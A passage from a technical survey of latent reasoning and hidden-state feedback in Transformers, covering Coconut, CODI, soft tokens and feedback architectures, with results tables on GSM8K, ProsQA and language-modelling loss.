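Here $i$ counts repetitions, not positions in the text. With 32 repetitions, the model's eight layers act like $2 + 4 \times 32 + 2 = 132$ layers. Other models repeat the whole stack. For example, Ouro runs its 48 layers four times, for an effective depth of 192 (Wang and Reid, 2026, *Looped Transformers under the Jacobian Lens*).

The extra steps can help considerably. After 180 billion training tokens, the model by Geiping and colleagues solved about 9% to 10% of the problems in GSM8K, a set of school mathematics questions, depending on the scoring. An ordinary model with the same number of parameters solved about 2%, but it used much less computation per token because it did not repeat a core.

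All positions go through the repetitions in parallel, so the number of serial steps for a prompt does not depend on its length. If the 16-layer model from the table ran its stack four times, it would need 64 steps for a prompt of 100 tokens or 10,000. Mozer and colleagues argue that recurrent depth only postpones the problem, because the state still moves upwards with each update and the repetitions just add more layers above it. Merrill and Sabharwal show that repeating the layers a number of times that grows with the logarithm of the text length is enough for regular languages.

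### What chain of thought adds

Chain of thought lets an ordinary Transformer write down its state. After reading 1,000 instructions, the model can write the arrangement produced by the first, then the one produced by the second, and so on. For each new token, it only has to look up the previous arrangement and the next instruction, which takes a constant number of layers.

How much chain of thought extends a Transformer's abilities depends on how many steps the model writes. Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) proved that, with a small change to the standard architecture, a number of steps proportional to the input length is enough to recognize any regular language. With a polynomial number of steps, Transformers can solve exactly the problems that ordinary computers can solve in polynomial time.

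Merrill and Sabharwal's later paper shows that the number of chain-of-thought steps needed to recognize regular languages has to grow faster than the logarithm of the input length $n$, again assuming that TC0 and NC1 differ. A chain of only about $\log n$ tokens adds little because, with a fixed vocabulary, the number of possible chains is polynomial in $n$. A constant-depth circuit could check them all at once and pick the one that the model would have written. A logarithmic number of added layers, however, is enough to recognize regular languages.

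Mozer and colleagues accept that chain of thought carries a state forward, but call it a "cop out" for inferences that people make automatically, such as working out which meaning of "bank" is intended. Writing these inferences out lengthens the text and requires a full run of the model for every token. Latent feedback could carry such a state alongside ordinary text, but the steps would be harder for people to follow.

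In decoding, feedback does not let a model solve any new problems with a polynomial number of tokens. A model with chain of thought can already solve every problem solvable in polynomial time, and a model with feedback also runs in polynomial time. Any advantage has to come from needing fewer tokens or from learning a solution more easily.

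## What happens when a hidden state replaces the token in reasoning?

Chain of thought lets an ordinary Transformer pass information from its deep layers back to its first layer, but only as tokens. Several groups have therefore trained models to feed back a vector instead of a token during reasoning. Most of them added this feedback to a pretrained language model.

### Coconut

Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues (2024), in *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space*, introduced the best-known of these methods, Coconut (short for Chain of Continuous Thought). A Coconut model switches between two modes. In language mode, it works like any other Transformer, and the next input is the embedding $e(x_{t+1})$ of the decoded token. In latent mode, it chooses no token, and its top hidden state at one position becomes the input to the first layer at the next:

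$$\text{language mode:}\quad h_{t+1}^0 = e(x_{t+1}) \qquad\qquad \text{latent mode:}\quad h_{t+1}^0 = h_t^L$$

Coconut has a latent mode in which a hidden state replaces the token as the model's next input. This needs no extra layers because hidden states and token embeddings have the same length. Hao and colleagues call each returned vector a continuous thought. A marker after the question starts latent mode, and a second marker ends it after a fixed number of continuous thoughts. The model then writes its answer. Coconut is a form of latent feedback, but some other forms return the hidden state together with the token.

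A pretrained model has never received its own hidden states as inputs, so it has to learn to use them. Hao and colleagues trained it in stages on questions with written solutions. At each stage, they replaced the first remaining written step with continuous thoughts. The table shows this for a solution with three steps and two continuous thoughts per step.

| Stage | What follows the question in training |
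|---|---|
| 0 | 10 ÷ 5 = 2, 2 × 2 = 4, 6 × 4 = 24, answer 24 |
| 1 | 2 continuous thoughts, 2 × 2 = 4, 6 × 4 = 24, answer 24 |
| 2 | 4 continuous thoughts, 6 × 4 = 24, answer 24 |
| 3 | 6 continuous thoughts, answer 24 |

Training rewards the model only for predicting the remaining text. The continuous thoughts have no targets of their own, so they only have to help predict that text, not reproduce the missing steps.

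Hao and colleagues tested Coconut on GSM8K and on two sets of logic questions with invented words, ProntoQA and ProsQA. A ProsQA question gives rules such as "Every dax is a wug" and asks which of two categories something belongs to. Many of the rules lead to dead ends. The base model was GPT-2, a 2019 model with 124 million parameters, so the scores are useful only for comparing methods.

| Training method | GSM8K | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
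|---|---|---|---|
| Written reasoning | 42.9% | 98.8% | 77.5% |
| Answer only | 16.5% | 93.8% | 76.7% |
| Coconut | 34.1% | 99.8% | 97.0% |
| Coconut without stages | 14.4% | 52.4% | 76.1% |
| Coconut's stages, with pause tokens instead of continuous thoughts | 24.1% | 100.0% | 96.6% |
| Coconut's stages, with nothing in place of the removed steps | 21.6% | 99.9% | 95.5% |

On GSM8K, Coconut did much better than answering directly but worse than written reasoning, though it generated only about a third as many tokens. On ProsQA, it beat written reasoning by almost 20 points. But the feedback explains little of that lead, because a model trained through the same stages with pause tokens, which are learned placeholders that carry no state from the previous position, scored almost as well. Returning the hidden state made a large difference only on GSM8K, about ten points.

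### Later training methods for mathematics

Shen, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *CODI*, blamed Coconut's stages for its deficit on GSM8K. If the model forgets something at one stage, they argue, the error carries over to the next. CODI has no stages. The same model learns two tasks at once: as a teacher, it reads and writes the full solution, and as a student, it produces six continuous thoughts and then the answer. Both versions end with "The answer is:", and training pulls the student's hidden states at the colon towards the teacher's in all $L$ layers:

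$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{match}} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{l=1}^{L}\left|h_{\text{teacher}}^l - h_{\text{student}}^l\right|$$

At the colon, the teacher has already read the written steps, so its states there should reflect them. Shen and colleagues left the last calculation out of the written solution because the teacher could otherwise copy the answer from it. With GPT-2, CODI scored 43.7% on GSM8K, nearly the same as the 44.1% for written reasoning. With Llama 3.2 1B, a newer and larger model, it scored 55.6%, compared with 61.6% for written reasoning. CODI was about 2.7 times as fast as written reasoning when the written solutions were only short equations.

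Wei, Liu and colleagues (2025) found in *SIM-CoT* that Coconut's accuracy generally improved as they raised the number of continuous thoughts from one to four, but collapsed to 12.5% with five. In the failed models, the thoughts had become nearly identical. They still contained numbers from the problem but had lost almost all information about which operations to perform.

The remedy adds a second model during training, which has to write out each step of the solution from the matching continuous thought. If the thought doesn't contain enough information, the second model fails, and the resulting error is used to adjust the weights that produced the thought. The second model isn't needed after training. The method raised Coconut's score with GPT-2 from 36.6% to 44.8%, slightly above the 42.7% for written reasoning in the same experiments. Adding it to CODI raised its score by 0.6 points with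 GPT-2 and 3.0 points with Llama 3.1 8B.

### Searching several paths at once

Hao and colleagues had a more ambitious explanation for Coconut's success on ProsQA. A continuous thought might keep several possibilities open, whereas a written step has to name one rule to follow. To test this, they interrupted the model after one or two continuous thoughts, made it continue in words, and measured the probabilities of the possible next categories. In one example, the most probable category after the first thought had a probability of only 0.33. After the second, the model gave 0.87 to a category that it could reach only through one of the other candidates, so it had apparently not committed to the most probable one.

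Zhu, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning by Superposition*, proved that such a search is possible in principle. Their problem is graph reachability: given a network of nodes and one-way connections, which of two candidate nodes can be reached from a starting node? They constructed weights for a two-layer Transformer in which the continuous thought after $c$ steps is the scaled sum of the embeddings $u_v$ of all nodes within $c$ steps of the start. If $V_c$ is the set of these nodes, then

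$$\text{thought}_c = \frac{1}{\sqrt{|V_c|}}\sum_{v \in V_c} u_v$$

They call such a sum a superposition. Suppose the connections are A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→F and G→H, and the question is whether F or H can be reached from A.

| Step | Nodes in the thought | Connections that start at one of them | New nodes for the next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | A | A→B, A→C | B, C |
| 1 | A, B, C | A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E | D, E |
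| 2 | A, B, C, D, E | A→B, A→C, B→D, C→E, E→F | F |
| 3 | A, B, C, D, E, F | the same five | none |

For each connection, the first layer gathers the two nodes at one position in the prompt. In the second layer, the current thought attends to every connection whose starting node it contains and adds the node at the other end. The feed-forward network then removes weak traces of irrelevant nodes and gives the remaining nodes equal weight. After three steps, the inner product of the thought with the embedding of F is $1/\sqrt{6} \approx 0.41$, and with that of H it is 0, so the model answers F.

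A model that writes one node at a time could also get there in three steps, by way of C and E. But if it tries B first, it reaches the dead end D and has to go back. More branches mean more chances to choose the wrong one, while the continuous thought follows all branches at once. The search needs at most as many continuous thoughts as the diameter of the graph, the greatest distance between two connected nodes.

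The best known method for written reasoning in a fixed-depth Transformer takes on the order of $n^2$ steps in a graph with $n$ nodes. Nobody has proved that written reasoning needs so many, and Zhu and colleagues list the question as open. Tirosh and colleagues nevertheless cite this comparison as if following a single path required that many steps.

The construction also assumes that all token embeddings are at right angles to each other, so that the model can identify exactly which ones a sum contains. This requires embeddings with at least as many dimensions as the vocabulary has tokens, far more than models such as GPT-J-6B have. Embeddings that are only roughly at right angles need fewer dimensions, but they interfere with each other more as more of them are added together.

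Zhu and colleagues then trained a two-layer model from scratch on ProsQA questions that took three or four steps. It solved nearly all of them with continuous thoughts. With written reasoning, the same architecture solved about 75%, and a 12-layer model solved 83%. The training data showed only the correct path, yet the thoughts also resembled the embeddings of other reachable nodes, especially those the search had just reached. The second layer attended far more to connections from reachable nodes than to other connections, as in the construction.

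### Do trained models search this way?

Rizvi-Martel, Rabusseau and Mosbach (2026), in *The Illusion of Superposition?*, found that the effect of replacing the token with a hidden state depends on how the model learned. They first added Coconut to GPT-2 and three other pretrained models with up to 1.7 billion parameters, and tested them on ProsQA. They then removed all continuous thoughts and checked which of the two possible answers the model gave a higher probability. GPT-2 scored 99.0% with and without them. The largest drop in any of the four models was one percentage point.

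Rizvi-Martel and colleagues passed the thoughts through the model's output matrix to see which tokens they corresponded to. The final answer dominated from the beginning. In a model with written reasoning, the next node on the path dominated in the early steps, and the answer dominated only at the end. The Coconut models had apparently learned to find the answer in a single run and then copy it from thought to thought. This fits the earlier finding that pause tokens worked almost as well as the thoughts.

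Small models trained from scratch behaved differently. On a simplified version of ProsQA, a two-layer model scored 94.5% with its continuous thoughts and 13.8% without them. In three runs of a similar experiment, the average was 96.0% with the thoughts and 30.9% without. Scores so far below 50% on a question with two options suggest that the model often named neither. This may be because it was trained to name an intermediate node after only a few thoughts, so the drop probably overstates how much the thoughts contribute. The content of the thoughts is better evidence, since they gave the most weight to the correct next node but kept considerable weight on the alternatives, as the theory predicts.

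Wide models did this better than deep ones. In a comparison of models with about 15 million parameters each, a two-layer model with 768 numbers per hidden state scored 96.0%. A 12-layer model with 320 numbers per hidden state scored 72.4% with its thoughts and 70.0% without them. This makes sense if a thought has to keep many nodes distinguishable in a single vector.

The contrast between new and pretrained models also appears in latent lookahead, a method that Noci, Bachmann and colleagues developed at Apple (*Thinking into the Future*, 2026). Before the model writes a token, it feeds its top hidden state back several times. During training, the first of these vectors must predict the next token of the text, the second the one after that, and so on. The vectors can all attend to each other, so the later ones can correct the first. The model then draws its token from that first vector. In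 a Sudoku, for example, two digits may seem possible in the first empty cell until the third cell rules one of them out.

| Task (two-layer models trained from scratch) | Ordinary training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0% | 86.0% | 93.5% |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5% | 12.5% | 35.5% |
| ProsQA | 80.5% | 82.5% | 91.8% |
| Mazes | 18.5% | 19.5% | 21.5% |

An ordinary model with 32 layers scored only 80.0% on the small Sudokus, so adding layers did not produce the same gain. But most of the benefit disappeared when latent lookahead was added to pretrained models. The accuracy of Qwen 2.5 0.5B rose from 46.3% to at most 47.0% on GSM8K and did not improve on Sudoku. Noci and colleagues suggest that pretrained models may already have learned to look ahead to some extent.

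### Soft tokens

A hidden state is an unfamiliar input for a pretrained model. A soft token stays closer to what the model knows, because it is an average of ordinary token embeddings, weighted by the probabilities $p_{t,k}$ that the model has just calculated:

$$\tilde{e}_t = \sum_k p_{t,k}\, e_k$$

In the earlier example of a close decision between three proof methods, the next input would be a mix of 40% of the embedding for "induction", 35% of the one for "contradiction" and 25% of the one for "construction". Soft Thinking, a method from 2025, uses such inputs without further training. The model reasons in soft tokens until the marker for the end of its reasoning becomes the most probable token, then writes its answer normally. The method was meant to let the model pursue several lines of reasoning at once.

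*LLMs are Single-threaded Reasoners* (Wu, Lu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with three reasoning models of 32 billion parameters on eight benchmarks in mathematics, science and programming. The table gives average scores, and its last row shows a variant with added randomness.

| Input during reasoning | DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen | QwQ | Skywork-OR1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampled token | 78.5% | 82.4% | 83.0% |
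| Most probable token | 71.6% | 82.6% | 76.9% |
| Soft token | 72.1% | 80.1% | 79.2% |
| Soft token with noise | 79.6% | 83.0% | 83.4% |

Plain soft tokens did worse than ordinary sampling in all three models. To find out why, Wu and colleagues compared QwQ's predictions after a soft token with its predictions after each of the token's main components alone. The prediction after the soft token was usually almost the same as after the most probable component, and very different from the prediction after the second most probable. They also built soft tokens by hand from 60% of one token and 40% of another with a different meaning. Continuations of both tokens appeared in the first two or three layers, but those of the 60% token dominated in the later layers. A model that always follows the most probable component behaves much like one that chooses the most probable token at every step, which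 often leads to repetitive text.

Rizvi-Martel and colleagues reached the same conclusion by a different method. In the middle of QwQ's reasoning, they replaced one soft token with its most probable component. The hidden states hardly changed, with an average cosine similarity of 0.996, where 1 means that two vectors point in the same direction. One reason is that QwQ's soft tokens involved little mixing. Their weights had an average entropy of about 0.26 bits, compared with 1.56 bits for the three proof methods above and 0.16 bits for a choice at 98%, 1% and 1%. When the weights were more spread out, they were often divided among punctuation marks or prepositions rather than different ideas.

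Training on ordinary text also seems to contribute. Rizvi-Martel and colleagues gave Pythia-1B, an open model, equal mixtures of random tokens. Its predictions still narrowed in the last layers, whereas those of a model with random weights stayed spread out. Across versions of Pythia saved during training, this tendency grew gradually. Next-token prediction rewards a model for settling on one continuation, and the model apparently does so even when its input is a mixture.

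Wu and colleagues improved soft tokens by adding random noise $g_k$ to the logarithm of each probability before mixing, a procedure called Gumbel-Softmax:

$$y_k = \frac{\exp\left((\log p_k + g_k)/\tau\right)}{\sum_j \exp\left((\log p_j + g_j)/\tau\right)}$$

The new weights $y_k$ replace the probabilities. At a very low temperature $\tau$, this amounts to sampling one token, while higher temperatures keep more of the mixture. The noisy soft tokens beat ordinary sampling by 0.4 to 1.1 points. Wu and colleagues chose the temperature after trying seven values, which may account for part of this small gain.

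The noise also makes reinforcement learning possible. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts a problem many times and is trained to make successful attempts more probable. The attempts must differ, and the probability of each must be calculable. Sampled tokens meet both conditions, but Coconut meets neither because it always produces the same continuous thoughts for the same question. Soft tokens with Gumbel noise vary between attempts, and their probability density follows a known formula. Wu and colleagues did not try this training themselves. According to Rizvi-Martel and colleagues, Butt and others have since used reinforcement learning to train continuous chains of thought, with results comparable to written reasoning on mathematics benchmarks.

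### Why these methods are hard to scale

Under teacher forcing, a written reasoning step serves as both a target and a ready-made input. A continuous thought has no target because no text specifies what it should contain, and the model must compute it with its current weights before using it as an input.

Without targets, the model has to learn useful thoughts from the final answer alone. Coconut failed to do this when trained without stages, scoring slightly lower on GSM8K than a model that answered directly. Coconut, CODI and SIM-CoT all avoid this problem by using written solutions in training, and *MUX* (2026) trains each latent vector to match a span of written reasoning. These methods therefore need many solved examples, and what the model learns may stay close to reasoning it could have written out.

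*Learn Your Own Thoughts* (Gatmiry, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes Abstract Token Curriculum, a training method that needs no written solutions because its only targets are the answers. Training begins with easy problems and one continuous thought, and adds another thought each time the problems become harder. In the main test, a two-layer model saw two identical, unconnected trees with 20 nodes each and had to decide which of two nodes belonged to the same tree as a given root. Both candidates occupied the same place in their trees, so the model had to follow the connections. It answered 99.9% of the questions correctly, compared with 63.5% for written reasoning. When either the thoughts or the gradual increase in difficulty was left out, accuracy was about 50%, which is chance. A version of Coconut with targets for the intermediate nodes also reached 99.9%, but it took 132 rounds of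 training to pass 95%, compared with 51 for Abstract Token Curriculum.

The method requires easier versions of each problem with known answers. These are simple to generate for a path through a tree, because any shorter path works, but it is much less clear what they would be for a legal argument or a large programming task.

The second difficulty is training time. To train on an example with $n$ continuous thoughts, Coconut runs the model $n+1$ times in sequence. With GPT-2's 12 layers and six thoughts, this takes 84 serial layer steps, whereas training on a written solution takes 12 regardless of its length. CODI also produces its thoughts one after another during training. Latent lookahead can process many text positions at once because its groups of vectors are independent of each other, but the vectors within each group must still be computed in sequence.

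The gradients then have to travel back through the whole chain (backpropagation through time), and the computer has to store the intermediate results of every run until they do. Gatmiry and colleagues tested following the gradients back through only the last five of 13 runs. The model still had to compute the thoughts in order, but memory fell from 5.78 to 1.55 gigabytes and the time per training step fell by 37%. However, the model then forgot the easier problems, and accuracy dropped to 51.0%. Returning to earlier training stages whenever their scores fell brought accuracy back up to 97.4%.

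This overhead is manageable for six thoughts after a short question. In pretraining, feeding back a state at every position would require a separate run for every token. But feedback may have to begin in pretraining. Wu and colleagues suspect that teaching a pretrained model to accept hidden states as inputs makes it lose some of what it learned, and Tirosh and colleagues doubt that training this late can adapt a model to such different inputs.

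## What can be fed back beside the token, and where should it enter?

Coconut replaces the decoded token with a hidden state during reasoning. Other designs keep the token and feed a hidden state back alongside it. The model still produces ordinary text, and in training it has a true next token to predict at every position, so nobody has to specify what the state should contain. These designs differ in which layer supplies the state, where it enters at the next position, and how the model merges it with the vector already there.

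### The Feedback Transformer

The 2020 model by Fan and colleagues, called the Feedback Transformer, returns states from all layers to all layers. When it has finished with position $t$, it combines the embedding and every layer's output at that position into one memory vector:

$$m_t = \sum_{l=0}^{L} \mathrm{softmax}_l(w)\, h_t^l$$

The weights come from one learned number per layer, plus one for the embedding, and are the same for every text. At later positions, each layer attends to these memory vectors instead of states from its own depth. Layer 1 can therefore use information from the top layer at any earlier position.

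In their experiments on large datasets, Fan and colleagues also made all layers share key and value matrices. Since every layer reads the same memory vector, the model then needs to cache only one key and one value per position, which would make a 32-layer model's cache 32 times smaller.

The drawback is that training had to go through the text one position at a time, because layer 1 needs $m_t$ at the next position.

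Fan and colleagues tested the Feedback Transformer on tasks that require a model to update a state many times. In one, the model read 100 moves on a small grid (step forward, turn left or turn right) and had to work out the final position. The ordinary Transformer reached 68% accuracy and the Feedback Transformer 100%. In another, the model had to track the variables in a program of 100 simple statements, such as "increase y by 1 if x equals 4".

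| Model | 3 variables | 5 variables |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer, 4 layers | 33.7% | 37.5% |
| Ordinary Transformer, 8 layers | 47.4% | 29.1% |
| LSTM, a recurrent network | 82.8% | 32.1% |
| Feedback Transformer | 99.1% | 92.6% |

The LSTM has to keep all variables in a single state vector, which may explain why it did so much worse with five of them. The Feedback Transformer has a memory vector for every position and can look up older ones. These tasks suit feedback particularly well, because the effect of a statement often depends on values that earlier statements changed. Most ordinary text does not need such exact tracking.

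Most later designs feed back only states from the previous position. Older states remain available indirectly, because a state that enters at position $t$ affects the keys and values the model stores for that position, and all later positions can attend to those.

### Entering at the input

The simplest place for a returned state is the bottom of the stack, where the token embedding enters. The Full-bandwidth Transformer by Wang and colleagues takes the top hidden state from the previous position and merges it with the embedding $e_t$ of the decoded token:

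$$h_t^0 = \left(W^H h_{t-1}^L\right) \odot \sigma\!\left(W^G e_t\right)$$

The function $\sigma$ turns each number into a value between 0 and 1, and $\odot$ multiplies two vectors number by number. The hidden state supplies the content, and the token only determines how much of each number is kept. Suppose $W^H h_{t-1}^L$ is (2.0, −1.0, 0.5). If the model has just chosen "all", the gate might be (0.9, 0.1, 0.5), so the input becomes (1.8, −0.1, 0.25). If it has chosen "the", the gate might be (0.2, 0.8, 0.5), and the same state produces (0.4, −0.8, 0.25).

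Wang and colleagues treat the two vectors unequally because they start from a model that already works with ordinary embeddings. If the two were summed to form the new input, the model could learn to ignore the unfamiliar state and keep relying on the token. But when they tested equal treatment in small models, they found no sign of this.

The two matrices $W^H$ and $W^G$ are the only major addition. With hidden states of 2,048 numbers, they would hold about 8.4 million weights, less than 1% of a model with one billion parameters. The rest of the stack and the cache format stay the same.

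This single connection lets shallow layers draw on much more of the computation at previous positions. In the earlier three-layer example, layer 1 at position 4 could draw on only three of the twelve vectors computed at positions 1 to 3. With feedback at the input, all twelve can influence it, although results from intermediate layers reach it only to the extent that the top state preserves them.

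*Recycler* (2026), a report by the research team ByteDance Seed, also returns a state at the input, but adds it to the embedding. Xiong and colleagues use the same kind of connection in their own design and write it as

$$h_t^0 = e_t + W_E\, \mathrm{RMSNorm}\!\left(h_{t-1}^L\right)$$

RMSNorm rescales a vector to a standard size. Xiong and colleagues initialize $W_E$ to zero, so the model starts out behaving as it did without feedback and gradually learns how much of the state to use.

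The idea for *Recycler* came from the small prediction heads that some language models have on top of the main network to guess several tokens ahead. At each step, the head receives a token embedding and the hidden state from the previous step. ByteDance Seed found that a head with about 2% of the main network's parameters could match the loss of a separate model about a quarter of the main network's size. The head builds on computation that the much larger network has already done, so this comparison mainly shows how much useful information the hidden state contains. It does not establish that a full-sized model would gain as much from its own previous state.

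According to *Recycler*, the method works best when introduced early in training but still helps when added later. The resulting models outperformed ordinary ones with two to three times as many parameters, with the largest gains in reasoning and mathematics.

### Entering in the middle layers

A state from the top layer is already shaped to predict the next token. If it enters at the bottom, it also has to pass through layers that mainly process individual words and grammar. *T2MLR* (Cai, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) instead takes the state after one middle layer and feeds it into an earlier middle layer at the next position, because studies of trained models have located most abstract reasoning in the middle layers.

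Let $s$ be the first layer of the chosen block and $f$ the last. The model keeps one additional vector $R_t$, which it updates after layer $f$:

$$R_t = \mathrm{RMSNorm}\!\left(h_t^f + R_{t-1}\right)$$

The vector thus contains the latest state together with traces of older ones. At the next position, the model merges it with the state $h = h_t^{s-1}$ that is about to enter layer $s$:

$$\tilde h = h + \tanh(\gamma_1)\, g_1 \odot h + \tanh(\gamma_2)\, g_2 \odot W R_{t-1}$$

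The model computes the gates $g_1$ and $g_2$, whose values lie between 0 and 1, from $h$ and $R_{t-1}$. This lets the model strengthen the current state in some dimensions and add the returned state in others. The learned numbers $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ start at zero, and since $\tanh(0) = 0$, the merged state at first equals $h$, so we can add the connection to an existing model without disrupting it. For hidden states of length $d$, the matrices for the gates and $W$ together hold about $5d^2$ weights.

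Cai and colleagues first pretrained models based on the open model SmolLM2-135M. Perplexity was lowest when the returned state covered only the middle 20% of the layers (six layers in a 30-layer model), rather than all of them. Feedback within the middle layers also consistently did better than feedback across all layers after training on four reasoning datasets, including ProsQA and mathematics questions. The advantage over ordinary Transformers persisted in models with up to one billion parameters and 50 billion training tokens.

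Cai and colleagues added the connection to an existing SmolLM2 model with 1.7 billion parameters and trained it briefly on mathematics, to show that feedback doesn't have to begin in pretraining. The model solved 39.9% of GSM8K, compared with 35.8% for the same model trained on the same data without the connection. On the harder MATH500, it scored 18.0% with the connection, against 12.8% without it.

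In these comparisons, both models were trained on the same data and had about the same number of parameters, but the model with feedback took more computation to train. Cai and colleagues normally refined the returned states in 16 parallel passes through the middle layers. During inference, the connection adds at most about 8% to the computation per token.

They also built a task that combines state tracking with lookup. Each input begins with a dictionary that assigns a random four-character string to each of the 120 permutations in S5. A series of up to 48 permutations follows, and after each one the model must give the current arrangement and its string. The dictionary changes with every input, so the model cannot memorise it.

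An ordinary four-layer Transformer can look up the strings, but its four layers can combine at most 16 permutations by merging them in pairs. A recurrent network can update the arrangement, but it must fit the whole dictionary into its state. Both failed to learn the task in 400,000 training steps. The model with feedback got nearly every sequence entirely right after 150,000 steps, at least for the lengths seen in training, which went up to 32. The returned state covered all four layers, so this result supports feedback in general but not entry at a middle layer in particular.

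### Entering through attention and the running sum

Instead of choosing one entry point, a model can make a returned state available to every layer. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Latent Recurrent Transformer*, do this in two ways. Let $m_{t-1}$ be the state from a chosen deep layer at the previous position, and $x_t^l$ the input to layer $l$ at the current one. One connection simply adds the returned state to the running sum that passes through the layers:

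$$\bar{x}_t^l = \alpha_l\, x_t^l + \gamma_l\, m_{t-1}$$

The learned number $\alpha_l$ starts at 1 and $\gamma_l$ at 0.1, so feedback is weak but active from the beginning. These models are trained from scratch, so they have no existing behaviour to preserve.

The other connection changes the keys and values that attention uses. Each layer computes its usual key $k$ and value $v$ from the current input, then adds a key and a value computed from the returned state:

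$$k_t^l = g_1 \odot k + g_2 \odot W_k\, m_{t-1}, \qquad v_t^l = g_1 \odot v + g_2 \odot W_v\, m_{t-1}$$

The gates $g_1$ and $g_2$ depend on the current input and start at 1. At each position, the cache holds information about both the current token and the deep state that preceded it. A later position that attends to "because", for example, can also access what the deep layers computed at the previous word. The cache does not grow, because the model adds the vectors instead of storing them separately. Huang and colleagues got worse results when they used keys and values from the returned state alone instead of the sum.

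The design adds 0.3% more parameters if all layers share the matrices $W_k$ and $W_v$, or about 5% if each layer has its own, which works somewhat better. In Huang and colleagues' tests at 1.3 and 2.1 billion parameters, models with feedback had lower loss and higher average scores on 22 language tasks than ordinary Transformers trained with the same amount of computation. They matched the loss of a Transformer that runs its layers three times for each token, but ran their own layers only once, taking 9% longer than an ordinary Transformer.

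### Many connections at once

Tang and Lu (2026), in *Turbo Connection*, link several deep layers directly to several shallower ones. If there is a connection from layer $s$ to layer $l$, they add a term to the output of layer $l$:

$$h_t^l = \mathrm{Layer}_l(\ldots) + \alpha D\, h_{t-1}^s$$

Each connection has its own matrix $D$, which starts at zero, so an existing model initially works as before. The multiplier $\alpha$, set to 100 by default, encourages the model to use the connections. Tang and Lu see the design as a built-in version of back-patching, the experiment in which Biran and colleagues moved deep states to shallower layers. Returning the state at the next position avoids the second run that back-patching needs.

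Tang and Lu added 15 to 45 connections to Llama 3 models with one and eight billion parameters and to Qwen 3 1.7B, then fine-tuned them on three tasks without written reasoning. In most comparisons, accuracy rose by between 0.9% and more than 10%. On parity, where the model has to say whether a string of up to 70 digits contains an odd number of ones, Qwen 3 reached 53.78% after ordinary fine-tuning, barely better than guessing, but 100% with the connections. They also report that using many connections worked much better than returning a single state.

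They interpret these gains as evidence that limited depth holds ordinary models back. The parity result supports a weaker claim, that feedback gives the model a much simpler solution to learn, in which it updates one bit after each digit. Constant-depth circuits can solve parity, the light switch problem described earlier, so limited depth does not make it impossible for an ordinary Transformer.

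This training also went through the text in order. Tang and Lu can speed it up by dividing the text into groups of $g$ tokens and returning each state to the token $g$ positions later. With groups of two, a text of 70 tokens takes 35 sequential steps, but the computation can also feed earlier results back into itself only half as many times.

Attention Latent Feedback, the design by Xiong and colleagues, goes further and lets the model choose its sources. It treats the attention part and the feed-forward part of each layer separately. Each part reads the outputs of all parts at its own depth or deeper at the previous position, then mixes their weighted average with its usual input:

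$$r_l = \sum_{i \ge l} w_i\, M_i\, v_i, \qquad \tilde{x}_l = (1-\lambda_l)\, x_l + \lambda_l\, r_l$$

Here $v_i$ is the output of part $i$ at the previous position, and $M_i$ adapts it slightly for its new use. The weights $w_i$ depend on the content of the outputs, and $r_l$ is the resulting weighted average. The model mixes $r_l$ with the usual input $x_l$, and the share of $r_l$, $\lambda_l$, starts at 1%. On ordinary Transformers, the model also rescales $r_l$ to the size of $x_l$. The average excludes shallower outputs because attention can already reach them. Xiong and colleagues combine this with the *Recycler* connection at the input.

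### Does the source matter more than the entry point?

The designs differ in too many ways for their results to show which choice matters most. Xiong and colleagues varied the source and the entry point separately in one eight-layer model with 1.6 billion parameters, of which 61 million are active for each token. The table gives the loss on held-out text in nats (natural-logarithm units).

| Returned state | Where it enters | Loss | Gain |
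|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 2.0577 | – |
| Top state | Input | 2.0388 | 0.0189 |
| State after layer 6 | Input | 2.0344 | 0.0233 |
| Top state | Every part of every layer | 2.0414 | 0.0163 |
| All outputs at the same depth or deeper | Every part of every layer | 2.0353 | 0.0224 |
| All of these, plus the top state | Every part, and the input | 2.0333 | 0.0244 |

The largest gain lowers perplexity by about 2.4%. Giving the top state to every part of every layer was no better than giving it to the input alone. Changing which layer the state came from helped more. Feeding the input a state from two layers below the top gained almost as much as the full design with all its connections. The difference is 0.0011 nats, below the 0.003 that Xiong and colleagues set as the threshold for a meaningful difference at this scale.

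In a ten-layer model, the best source was also a layer below the top, which beat the top layer by 0.0041 nats. In both models, sources near the bottom were clearly worse. The top layer is probably not the best source because its state mainly represents a prediction of the next token, and the next position receives that token as input anyway. This agrees with *Future Lens*, where information about tokens further ahead was easiest to extract from middle layers.

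The full design learned a similar pattern, with most of the weight on outputs from the same depth and the next three parts above it. When Xiong and colleagues replaced the learned weights with a plain average of these four outputs, the model kept 94% of the gain at 1.6 billion parameters (eight layers) and 89% at 4 billion (twelve layers), so the learned weights were more useful in the larger model.

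The best entry point may depend on the rest of the architecture. In a variant where each layer can vary how much it draws on each shallower layer, returning the top state to the input gained only 0.0113 nats, while feedback to every part gained 0.0222. Xiong and colleagues did not test whether returning a state from a lower layer to this variant's input would do better. Most comparisons in the table also rest on a single training run.

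### Extra positions between the tokens

All of the designs so far run the stack once per token. Huang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Trading Depth for Time in Recurrent Transformers*, add extra runs in between. After each token, their model processes one or more thought positions, which receive a hidden state instead of a token embedding. Let $F$ be a full run through the stack, whose first argument is the input and second the state returned through the connections inside the layers. If $z_t^{(0)}$ is the top state after the token and $z_t^{(j)}$ the one after thought position $j$, then a model with $K$ thought positions computes

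$$z_t^{(0)} = F\!\left(e_t,\, z_{t-1}^{(K)}\right), \qquad z_t^{(j)} = F\!\left(z_t^{(j-1)},\, z_t^{(j-1)}\right)$$

The model uses the last of these states to predict the next token and also feeds that state in when processing the token. PonderLM-2, an earlier design, also uses thought positions but does not feed the final thought state directly to the next token.

The thought positions use the same weights as the tokens, so they add serial computation without adding layers. The natural comparison is with a model that has twice as many layers. The table shows bits per byte (lower is better) for two model sizes after training on the same amount of text.

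| Model | Time per token | 16 layers | 20 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary Transformer | 1.0 | 0.818 | 0.788 |
| Ordinary Transformer, twice the layers | 2.0 | 0.798 | 0.767 |
| Ordinary layers run twice per token | 2.0 | 0.804 | 0.774 |
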